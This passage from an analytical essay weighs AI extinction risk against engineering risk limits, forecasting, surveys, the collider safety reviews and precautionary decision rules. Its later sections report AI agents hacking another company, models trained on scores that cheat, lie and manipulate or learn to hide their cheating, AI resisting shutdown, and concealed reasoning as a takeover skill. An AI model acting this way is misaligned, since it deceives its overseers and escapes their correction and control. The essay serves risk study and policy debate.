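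An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher point out that a company could accept the warning about extinction and still choose to tolerate the risk for now. The method doesn't force companies to stop, but it helps to separate two disagreements that people often confuse, about whether a danger exists and about whether it justifies stopping.

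However, the chart doesn't determine where each harm belongs on it. Hubinger probably wouldn't class extinction as unlikely. He and a sceptic could both use the chart and still disagree on the points that matter to the decision, but they would at least know that they disagreed about a probability and not about each other's motives. The chart also contains no risk limit, so they would have to agree on one separately.

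Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics would refuse to take part. Some people see risk as a matter of politics and power, and think that measuring a danger already favours those who chose to measure it. The linguist Emily Bender has called those who warn of extinction "not natural allies" of people concerned with present harms. Sætra and Danaher see perhaps a slim chance of cooperation with critics like her on particular measures, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military AI.

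### Who chooses the number

The critics also have a point about numerical limits, because choosing one is partly a moral decision. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. This technical-sounding limit rests on the judgement that a new danger is acceptable if it adds very little to the old ones.

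Someone could apply the same reasoning to extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. A thousandth of that is one in ten million, so the limit for AI would be 100 times stricter than Hendrycks's. But if the comparison included nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which Ord considers far more dangerous, the limit would be much looser. We can't calculate which comparison is right, or whether the limit should be lower for the sake of people not yet born.

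Compton's case shows how much can depend on one person's judgement. Buck quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Most people would probably agree, but it was an extraordinary judgement to make for everyone on earth. He and Oppenheimer discussed the danger in secret, and nobody outside the project could question their reasoning or their risk limit.

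A defender of engineering limits can accept all of this and ask for a better procedure for setting them. Aviation and dam limits also depend on moral choices, and people tolerate them partly because public bodies set them openly and can revise them. A limit set this way would partly answer Coxon's complaint that private companies are deciding alone, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that nobody may impose the risk without each person's consent.

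People don't have to agree on a moral theory to agree that a particular risk is too high. Hubinger's estimate is over five times the risk that Aaronson would accept. A believer in moral duties and a cautious utilitarian could both reject a project that dangerous without settling on an exact limit. Not everyone would agree on which risks are too high, though, since some of Jones's planners would accept a 29% risk in return for growth and much longer lives.

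### Harms that do not look like accidents

Andrew Critch, the Berkeley researcher whose estimate of AI professionals' views Hendrycks cites, has raised a problem that no choice of risk limit would fix. In a scenario he published in 2021, companies gradually hand over their management to AI because companies that don't do so lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and eventually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. No system malfunctions, and nobody can trace the catastrophe to a particular release.

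Sætra and Danaher mention a milder version, in which society slowly loses control of its water and electricity as these come to depend on AI. Aaronson expects that if civilisation ends, the survivors will still be able to argue about how much AI contributed.

Engineers usually analyse an accident by tracing it to particular failures and estimating how likely each one is. That works for a model that escapes from a company's servers, but it works badly for Critch's scenario, because each step could pass any sensible limit. No single hospital has a meaningful chance of ending the human race by letting AI manage its staff rota. The danger in Critch's scenario comes from many such steps combined, just as the climate can warm even if every car passes its emissions test.

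The obvious solution is to limit how much society depends on AI overall, as countries try to limit total carbon emissions. A government could require, for example, that people remain able to run the power grid without AI, and inspectors could check this by switching the AI off for a day. This wouldn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but officials would have to work out in advance which kinds of dependence were dangerous. A developer that kept its own models within the limits also couldn't stop its customers from becoming dependent on another developer's models.

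## Whether the odds are known well enough to steer research

A risk limit can stop a training run only if someone can tell whether the run exceeds it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody can tell this when the risk is human extinction from AI. In their main essay on the subject, "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" (July 2024), they write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, a sensible reader would ask for the evidence and give the number itself no weight.

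Trustworthy probabilities usually come from a record of past events or from a theory. A car insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers, and an engineer without such a record can sometimes use the physics of metals to calculate when a new part will fail. Nobody has a record of extinctions caused by AI or an accepted theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing, even when it is expressed as a number.

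In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, and paid them to argue about humanity's chances of survival. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few of them changed their minds after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence that someone can forecast rare catastrophes, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating them. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the probability a forecaster gave to something that didn't happen. The penalty is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but only 0.0001 for a forecast of 1%, and even less for a forecast of one in 10,000. A forecaster could therefore overstate every rare danger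 a hundredfold and still have an excellent score.

Other sceptics question the forecasters' expertise. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, says most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. In biology, for example, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, compares making a lethal virus to building with Lego without instructions in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that RAND, a research organisation, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear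 weapons because of the safeguards in command systems. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, people rather than an autonomous AI were in charge.

These are good reasons to doubt anyone who says that today's models could kill everybody. But Hubinger also calls the risk from today's models low, and RAND added that its conclusion on nuclear weapons could change if AI entered the chain of decisions. The disagreement is about later systems, and a microbiologist has less of an advantage over a computer scientist in judging those.

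Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is hard to test in this way. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in 10,000 should, if humanity survives the decade, lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%. The lower figure is just as hard to test, because survival would barely confirm it.

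The steps that might lead to a catastrophe are easier to test. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds that the bleakest forecasts share three steps (an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment) and checks each against the record of 2023 to 2025. In summer 2026, after that record ended, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The incident was very far from extinction, but it shows how quickly a list of things AI has never done can go out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan's critics have also made a testable prediction. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough that the pair's claims about what it can't do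 no longer matter.

Geoffrey Hinton agrees with the sceptics about the risk, saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, but he still calls 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". That sounds inconsistent, and a critic could fairly ask what would make an estimate unreasonable. Yet if the evidence is too weak to support 10%, it is also too weak to support one in a million, the kind of figure an engineer would need to approve the run.

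### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Another sceptical argument doesn't depend on the odds. In "AI and the Falling Sky" (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues retell a Buddhist story about a hare who feels a fruit land on its head, decides that the earth is breaking up and starts a stampede. They caution against considering extinction in isolation, because doing so pushes aside existing ethical problems, such as discrimination by AI systems. Sætra and Danaher hoped ordinary risk management might ease this complaint.

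Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In their three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

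This is fairly strong evidence against the diversion of public attention. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time to pass laws, or foundations, which can't give the same dollar to two projects. Jecker and her colleagues could be right about those groups. But their argument has little bearing on a researcher deciding whether to postpone a training run. A team that postpones its run because of extinction risk takes nothing away from people who suffer discrimination, and the delay might give it time to fix some of the faults that harm them.

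### What researchers say they believe

At first glance, AI researchers seem to side with Jecker. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 of them, in more than 90 countries, the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, about the same share as bias or privacy. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. The share was similar in universities and in industry.

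Karanam concludes that researchers are not very concerned about extinction, but the question can't establish that because it was only about people's greatest worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and is certain to spread misinformation may well write "misinformation". The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, with 4.0%, as were advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category.

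In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences for probabilities. It received responses from 2,778 people, about 15% of those it contacted. Different respondents saw different versions of the question.

| What might happen | Median probability |
|---|---|
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad", for example human extinction | 5% |
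| AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because people are unable to control advanced AI | 10% |

The last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The researchers who saw this version apparently gave higher answers because the question described a way for the disaster to happen. This is a strong illustration of Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since a few extra words doubled an estimate that should have stayed the same or fallen.

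The same survey can also give different impressions of the risk, depending on which statistic is reported. The median answer to the question about the next 100 years was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. People who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. That may mean that the arguments are persuasive, or that worried people spend more time on them.

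The largest numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. In each round the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations added no new safeguards. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance, at 21.5%. Assuming practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

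But a "catastrophe" here can be much smaller than extinction. A million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, would count. So would a financial loss of over $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded. The 18 risks also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If the risks were separate and independent, the experts' answers would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years, which few of them can have intended. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

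The figures 3.4%, 5% and 21.5% are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other. The surveys do show that more than a few eccentrics take extinction seriously. They don't supply the missing evidence for any particular number, because the respondents may all share the same mistake, and averaging their guesses wouldn't remove it.

### Why a reassuring calculation can mislead

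If someone did produce a careful argument that a run was safe, a reader would still have to ask how likely the argument was to be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in a 2010 paper called "Probing the Improbable". Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

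The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it is flawed. Each part counts in proportion to how likely that case is.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand reports of this quality has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility that the report is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refined their work until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

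One in a thousand is a fair estimate of how often experts make serious errors. They can choose the wrong theory, apply the right theory to too simple a model, or make arithmetic mistakes. Los Alamos physicists correctly concluded in LA-602 that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the air, but the laboratory also designed the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

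Both probabilities in the formula need a basis, including the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Otherwise, since nobody is completely certain that a new flavour of yoghurt won't end the world, someone could invent two small probabilities, multiply them and demand a ban. But no one has any reason to expect a disaster from yoghurt in the first place, and finding a mistake in the proof of its safety wouldn't provide one.

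A second argument also helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million. If the risk is one in a thousand when both are flawed, the second part of the formula falls to one in a billion.

### How physicists reviewed their colliders

Physicists have had to make arguments of this kind about their own machines. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same. Brookhaven asked four physicists to look into it. They gave theoretical reasons why the collider wouldn't make a dangerous strangelet, and pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays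 with comparable energy.

That second argument has a gap, because a strangelet that a cosmic ray created on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it did any damage, whereas one from a collider could be nearly at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, instead considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. If these collisions could produce dangerous strangelets, some would be slow enough to fall into stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see far more exploding stars than they do. From this they calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was below two in 100 million.

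The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that this was far less comforting than it sounded. With six billion people alive, a risk of two in 100 million could mean 120 deaths on average, and the most cautious of the Brookhaven group's bounds allowed 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent found that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation, the collider's risk could be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year, even if future generations were ignored.

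Kent objected that people had treated the astronomical bounds as sufficient by themselves, without asking how small a risk to the whole world ought to be. He didn't claim that the risk was as high as these bounds allowed. A bound is only the highest the risk could be, given one body of evidence, and the Brookhaven physicists relied mainly on their theoretical argument.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, raised a similar worry about microscopic black holes. Theory predicted that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this, so Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. Black holes made by cosmic rays might fly straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival couldn't rule out danger from slower ones made by the LHC. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop black holes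 made by cosmic rays, and astronomers can see that some of these stars have survived for a very long time. The best feature of the LHC review is that Giddings and Mangano looked for a second argument that didn't rely on the first.

AI researchers can't make the same kind of argument. There is no natural record, going back billions of years, of what superintelligent systems do, and no theory limits what such a system could do in the way that known physics limits the energy of a collision. A flawed safety argument would also leave more reason for worry about a superintelligence than about the LHC. The LHC danger was a speculation that hardly anyone had a positive reason to believe, whereas the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey puts the danger from AI at 5% or more. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but the argument behind that figure has a 10% chance of being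 flawed. If the risk is 5% when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the calculated figure.

### Estimating the odds from survival stories

Without a theory or a record, people who want a number for AI have to break the future into steps. Most of them describe how a disaster might unfold. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do the opposite and ask how humanity might escape one. The three philosophers find four main ways:

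- Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- Powerful AI arrives, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- Some AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity needs only one of the four escapes to work. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The table shows the results for several imaginary people. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that an escape works if the ones before it have failed.

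| | Barriers | Ban | Goals | Detection | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is over 6,000 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates for each step differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each escape faces serious obstacles, so the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and the risk is probably at least 5%, but they don't claim to know which row is right. Scientific barriers might not stop AI progress, because so much talent and money is going into it. A ban would require every country to give up something it wants. An AI's goals may conflict with ours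 if resources are scarce or if we try to control it. Detection would have to keep working as AI systems became more capable.

The most useful part of their method is a consistency check. Someone who gives the first two escapes a combined chance of 80% must accept a 20% chance of living alongside extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, they must also believe that at least one of the other two escapes has a more than 75% chance of working in that case. Many people who call the risk negligible have probably never considered whether they believe this.

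But the result depends heavily on how one divides up the future. Adding a fifth escape with a 50% chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left out other ways to survive. One could also describe the future as a series of dangers, each of which humanity has to survive. With four dangers and a 50% chance of surviving each, the risk of destruction is almost 94%. Both descriptions sound plausible, and Cappelen and colleagues use something like the second when they argue that repeated periods of danger would eventually defeat any system of detection.

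Their 5% also covers more than Hubinger's 10%, since it spans a few thousand years and includes a drastic fall in population and a loss of human autonomy. A reader could accept it and still think the danger in the next decade is tiny.

The preprint contains a small example of the problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described. It puts the risk between about 24% and 81% for a "hesitant pessimist" who thinks each escape has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The slip doesn't affect the argument, but a similar one could matter in a calculation used to approve a training run.

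### What follows from not knowing

In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should be slow to restrict AI on the basis of estimates of the odds of catastrophe. They allow that precaution is sometimes right, but say it needs a stronger justification when nobody has clear evidence that the harm will occur. It needs an even stronger one if it restricts companies for what other people might do with their products, or if it bypasses the normal process of making laws. They point out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and at times military force, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is harder to get than anything AI developers need.

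Narayanan and Kapoor also think strict measures could backfire. In the original essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. If they are right, AI's downsides will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse. They recommend that governments work to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. In September 2026, without responding directly to Hubinger's figure, they argued that alignment alone can't keep AI safe, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They would add human oversight and monitoring, use AI to defend against AI attacks, and prepare critical services to recover.

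Most of these measures are worth having whether the risk of extinction is 10% or one in a million, which is their great attraction. Recovery is the exception, because no one can prepare to recover from extinction the way a city can restore its power grid after a cyberattack. Resilience helps prevent extinction only by stopping smaller disasters from growing into it.

This argument is persuasive when applied to governments. A state that forbids people to do something owes them reasons they can examine, and a private hunch that the odds are 10% is not such a reason. But a researcher who decides not to start a run isn't coercing anybody or bypassing a legislature. People often turn down risky ventures on evidence that wouldn't justify a law, and we don't usually consider them unscientific for it.

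Not knowing the odds also makes it hard to conclude that the risk is low enough. A researcher might be 90% sure that Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the future of AI, think that the risk of extinction would then be one in a million, and accept Hinton's 10% if they are wrong. By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, the total risk is about 1%, a thousand times the limit that Hendrycks proposed for a whole century. If the researcher treats Hinton's 10% as a guess and replaces it with 0.1%, the total is about one in 10,000, still ten times the limit. To reach the limit with Hinton's figure, the researcher would have to be about 99.99% sure that Narayanan and Kapoor were right, and Narayanan and Kapoor claim only to describe the median outcome.

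The same formula should lower the estimates of researchers who think the risk is high. If an argument for a 50% risk has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, the total risk is about 25%. Doubt about arguments tends to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones, which leaves many people with an estimate far above any risk limit used in engineering but far below certainty.

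A commenter on the forum essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* distinguishes being conservative in predictions from being conservative in decisions. Early in the COVID pandemic, many epidemiologists were cautious in saying that they lacked evidence that masks worked, but they didn't suggest wearing masks anyway, which would have been the cautious decision. Similarly, a scientist who declines to forecast extinction because the evidence is poor can also decline to start a training run, because the evidence that it is safe is just as poor. The commenter doubts that this distinction explains much of the dispute about AI, since many researchers don't consider extinction a possible outcome.

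Wearing a mask is a small burden, but a delayed AI system might have cured diseases or reduced some other danger to humanity. Those benefits are uncertain too, and someone who thinks waiting is the greater danger can use the same ignorance to argue for speed. The sceptics are right that the odds of extinction are too poorly known for anyone to put a single figure into Jones's formulas and follow the result. But a developer can't use their argument to show that its next system falls below a risk limit. If the developer has to show that before it starts, not knowing the odds is a reason to wait.

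## How to choose when the harm is irreversible and the odds are unknown

A developer with no credible estimate of the danger still has to decide whether to start the training run. One rule that needs no probabilities is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the run would gain 10 if the new system is safe and lose 50 if it is dangerous, while not starting would gain and lose nothing. A developer following maximin would not start, because losing nothing is better than losing 50.

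Under maximin, the team would reach the same answer if a safe system gained ten million instead of ten, or if everyone agreed the chance of danger was one in a trillion. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi made fun of the rule by imagining a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so maximin tells him to take the dull job. Sensible people don't make decisions this way, and anyone who wants AI researchers to use maximin has to explain why the researchers' situation is different.

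### When the worst outcome should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to do that in a 2006 paper called "A Core Precautionary Principle". He took three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls and added the last one below:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
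- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can't accept.
- The outcomes they fear are realistic.

Under these conditions, the New Yorker can fly, since airlines have good accident statistics and he cares a lot about the better job. The AI team meets the first condition if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the odds, and extinction clearly meets the third. The fourth excludes the yoghurt that might end the world. It also means the team still has to judge probability roughly, because a realistic outcome is one that isn't absurdly unlikely. But the team can do this without knowing whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

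*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured what people mean by precaution, and instead proposes several practices from navigation. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and stay well clear of the rocks, and it would be odd to ask which is the strongest form of caution. An AI team also has options between starting a training run and abandoning it, such as training a smaller model first. Maximin does little to help the team choose among them if each could conceivably end in disaster.

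*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. Some people are averse to ambiguity, so when they lack sharp probabilities they decide as if the odds were unfavourable. Others are averse to risk, and give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds. In the example above, the run has a positive expected value only if the chance of danger is below one in six. An ambiguity-averse researcher who thinks the chance is between 1% and 20% would assume it is 20% and refuse the run. Evidence that narrowed the range to 1–5% would change their mind, but it might not satisfy a risk-averse colleague.

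In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2006) defends extra precautions against catastrophe without requiring maximin. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Calculating expected value carefully and acting on it promptly would fix the first two problems, so only the lack of probabilities calls for a different rule. Sunstein's principle is less demanding than maximin, but a company could claim to follow it by spending slightly more on monitoring.

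### The victims of delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*). Versions of this objection to precaution are much older than the dispute about AI. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts a mild form of precaution from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But he objects to stronger forms that demand precaution wherever harm is possible. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but may let others die of the disease it treats, so a strong enough principle would forbid both approving the drug and banning it.

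In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson argued that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, it is also enough to forbid one, because the precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For example, a pause in AI development might lead two countries to fight over a hidden data centre, and the war might turn nuclear.

Gardiner's conditions answer the objection when the benefits of going ahead are modest. If the run would produce a slightly better chatbot, people who have to wait lose some convenience, and few of them would much mind losing it to rule out extinction.

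They answer it less well if the system would cure most diseases. It would be strange to say that people who died waiting for the system cared little about the gain, even if humanity still got the cures ten years later.

Gardiner's conditions don't settle the choice if waiting could also end in catastrophe. If nuclear war is a realistic danger and only a superintelligence could remove it, both building and waiting have an unacceptable worst outcome. The team would then have to ask which outcome is more likely, and maximin was supposed to make that question unnecessary. The conditions therefore support delay most strongly for systems that few people badly need. For the systems that people want most, the team has to compare the harms of delay with its benefits.

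### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed a way to make that comparison in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined a planner deciding whether to preserve wilderness or develop it. The planner can put off development until next year but can't undo it. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, a planner who develops it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Claude Henry, working independently, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known its *option value*.

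Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

In the training run example, suppose the system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and waiting reduces the value of its benefits by 1 because people get them later. If the team learns whether the system is dangerous while it waits, it builds the system only if it is safe. If the team learns nothing, it builds the system anyway.

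| | System is safe (90%) | System is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing and build | 9 | −51 | 3 |

If *q* is the chance that waiting reveals the truth, waiting is worth

8*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 5*q*

which is more than 4 whenever *q* is above one in five. The truth is worth 5 to the team because it removes a one in ten chance of losing 50. Waiting costs a fifth of that, so it pays if it has better than a one in five chance of success.

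The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the team could switch off a dangerous system after it had done only 2 units of damage, building now would be worth 9 − 0.2, or 8.8. That is better than waiting, even if waiting were certain to reveal whether the system was dangerous. Someone who believes a rogue AI would be easy to switch off therefore has good reason to build and see what happens. In lectures he published with Wiblin, Paul Christiano argues that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds, partly because a capable AI might use hacking, politics and persuasion against the people trying to do it.

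Even an imperfect test can be worth waiting for when the possible loss is moderate. Suppose the test passes every safe system but also misses some dangerous ones. In the example, waiting is worthwhile if the test catches more than one dangerous system in five. But if a dangerous system would lose 5,000 instead of 50, the team shouldn't build even a system that passes unless the test catches more than 98% of dangerous ones. When the possible loss is extinction, the team therefore needs a very good test.

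Option value also leaves out part of what people mean when they call extinction irreversible. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something so distinctive that nothing could replace it. A company that publishes a harmless model loses flexibility, because it can never recall all the copies, but it destroys nothing irreplaceable. Extinction would involve both kinds of loss. People who think no benefit could make up for it can accept the argument for waiting but reject the figure of 50, and with it the conclusion that a 10% risk can be worth taking.

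### Learning by waiting and learning by building

Two teams could agree on every payoff in the table and still disagree about what to do, because one expects to learn the truth by waiting and the other by building. OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment" is based on the assumption that much of the knowledge comes from building. As NDTV describes it, the company releases each model, learns from its problems and fixes them in the next. OpenAI argued in a 2023 statement, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the danger of having only one chance to get things right. NDTV compares the general idea to building a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space.

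Good evidence supports this view. Christiano warns that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people. Researchers know this mainly because companies built such models and watched them. It's hard to believe that anyone who waited in 2014 would have learned as much just by thinking.

Releasing a weaker model first can also be better than either choice in the table. Suppose the weaker model gains 1 if the company's method is safe and loses 5 if it isn't, and that releasing it takes as long as waiting would. Before counting the delay, the small release is worth 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If *r* is the chance that it reveals whether the stronger system is safe, the whole plan is worth

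0.4 − 1 + 4 + 5*r* = 3.4 + 5*r*

That is better than building the stronger system immediately if *r* is above 12%. Waiting without a release is better only if it is at least eight percentage points more likely to reveal the truth. The plan also assumes that the damage from the weaker model is limited and that its behaviour is evidence of how the stronger one would behave.

Geoffrey Irving doubts the second assumption. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an October essay in Time, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This is a rough estimate, reflecting several fundamental disputes about AI that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve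 while there is still time to change course. He therefore wants AI development to pause now.

Irving had explained his doubts at greater length in a June interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, and all of the companies' evidence comes from before that point. If developers fail to make a model more capable, they notice that it is weak and try again, but they may not get a second attempt if they fail to align a superintelligence.

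He illustrated the problem with Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. Then they trained it to write poetry too. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but this didn't carry over to poetry, and it would readily write horrible racist poems.

A defender of iterative deployment could fairly say that the story supports their side. The researchers saw the racist poems, nobody died, and they could train the model again. The story supports Irving only if a similar failure in a superintelligence would be hidden or impossible to repair. He thinks it could be hidden. According to a summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026), he regards the ability to conceal thoughts as one of four skills an AI would need to kill everyone, along with hacking, persuasion, and planning and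 coordination between agents. He says this ability is increasingly common in the most capable models. The better a model hides its thoughts, the less its developers can learn from watching it behave well.

Christiano adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If that happens, a company that fixes each model's visible problems in the next one could make the remaining problems harder to find and mistake this for progress.

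The attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company is evidence for both sides. Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. Developers learned this from real systems while the damage was still limited, as supporters of iterative deployment predict. NDTV reports that OpenAI then paused its most advanced training. But the attack also makes it less safe to assume that the next failure will be limited.

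### What a pause would be for

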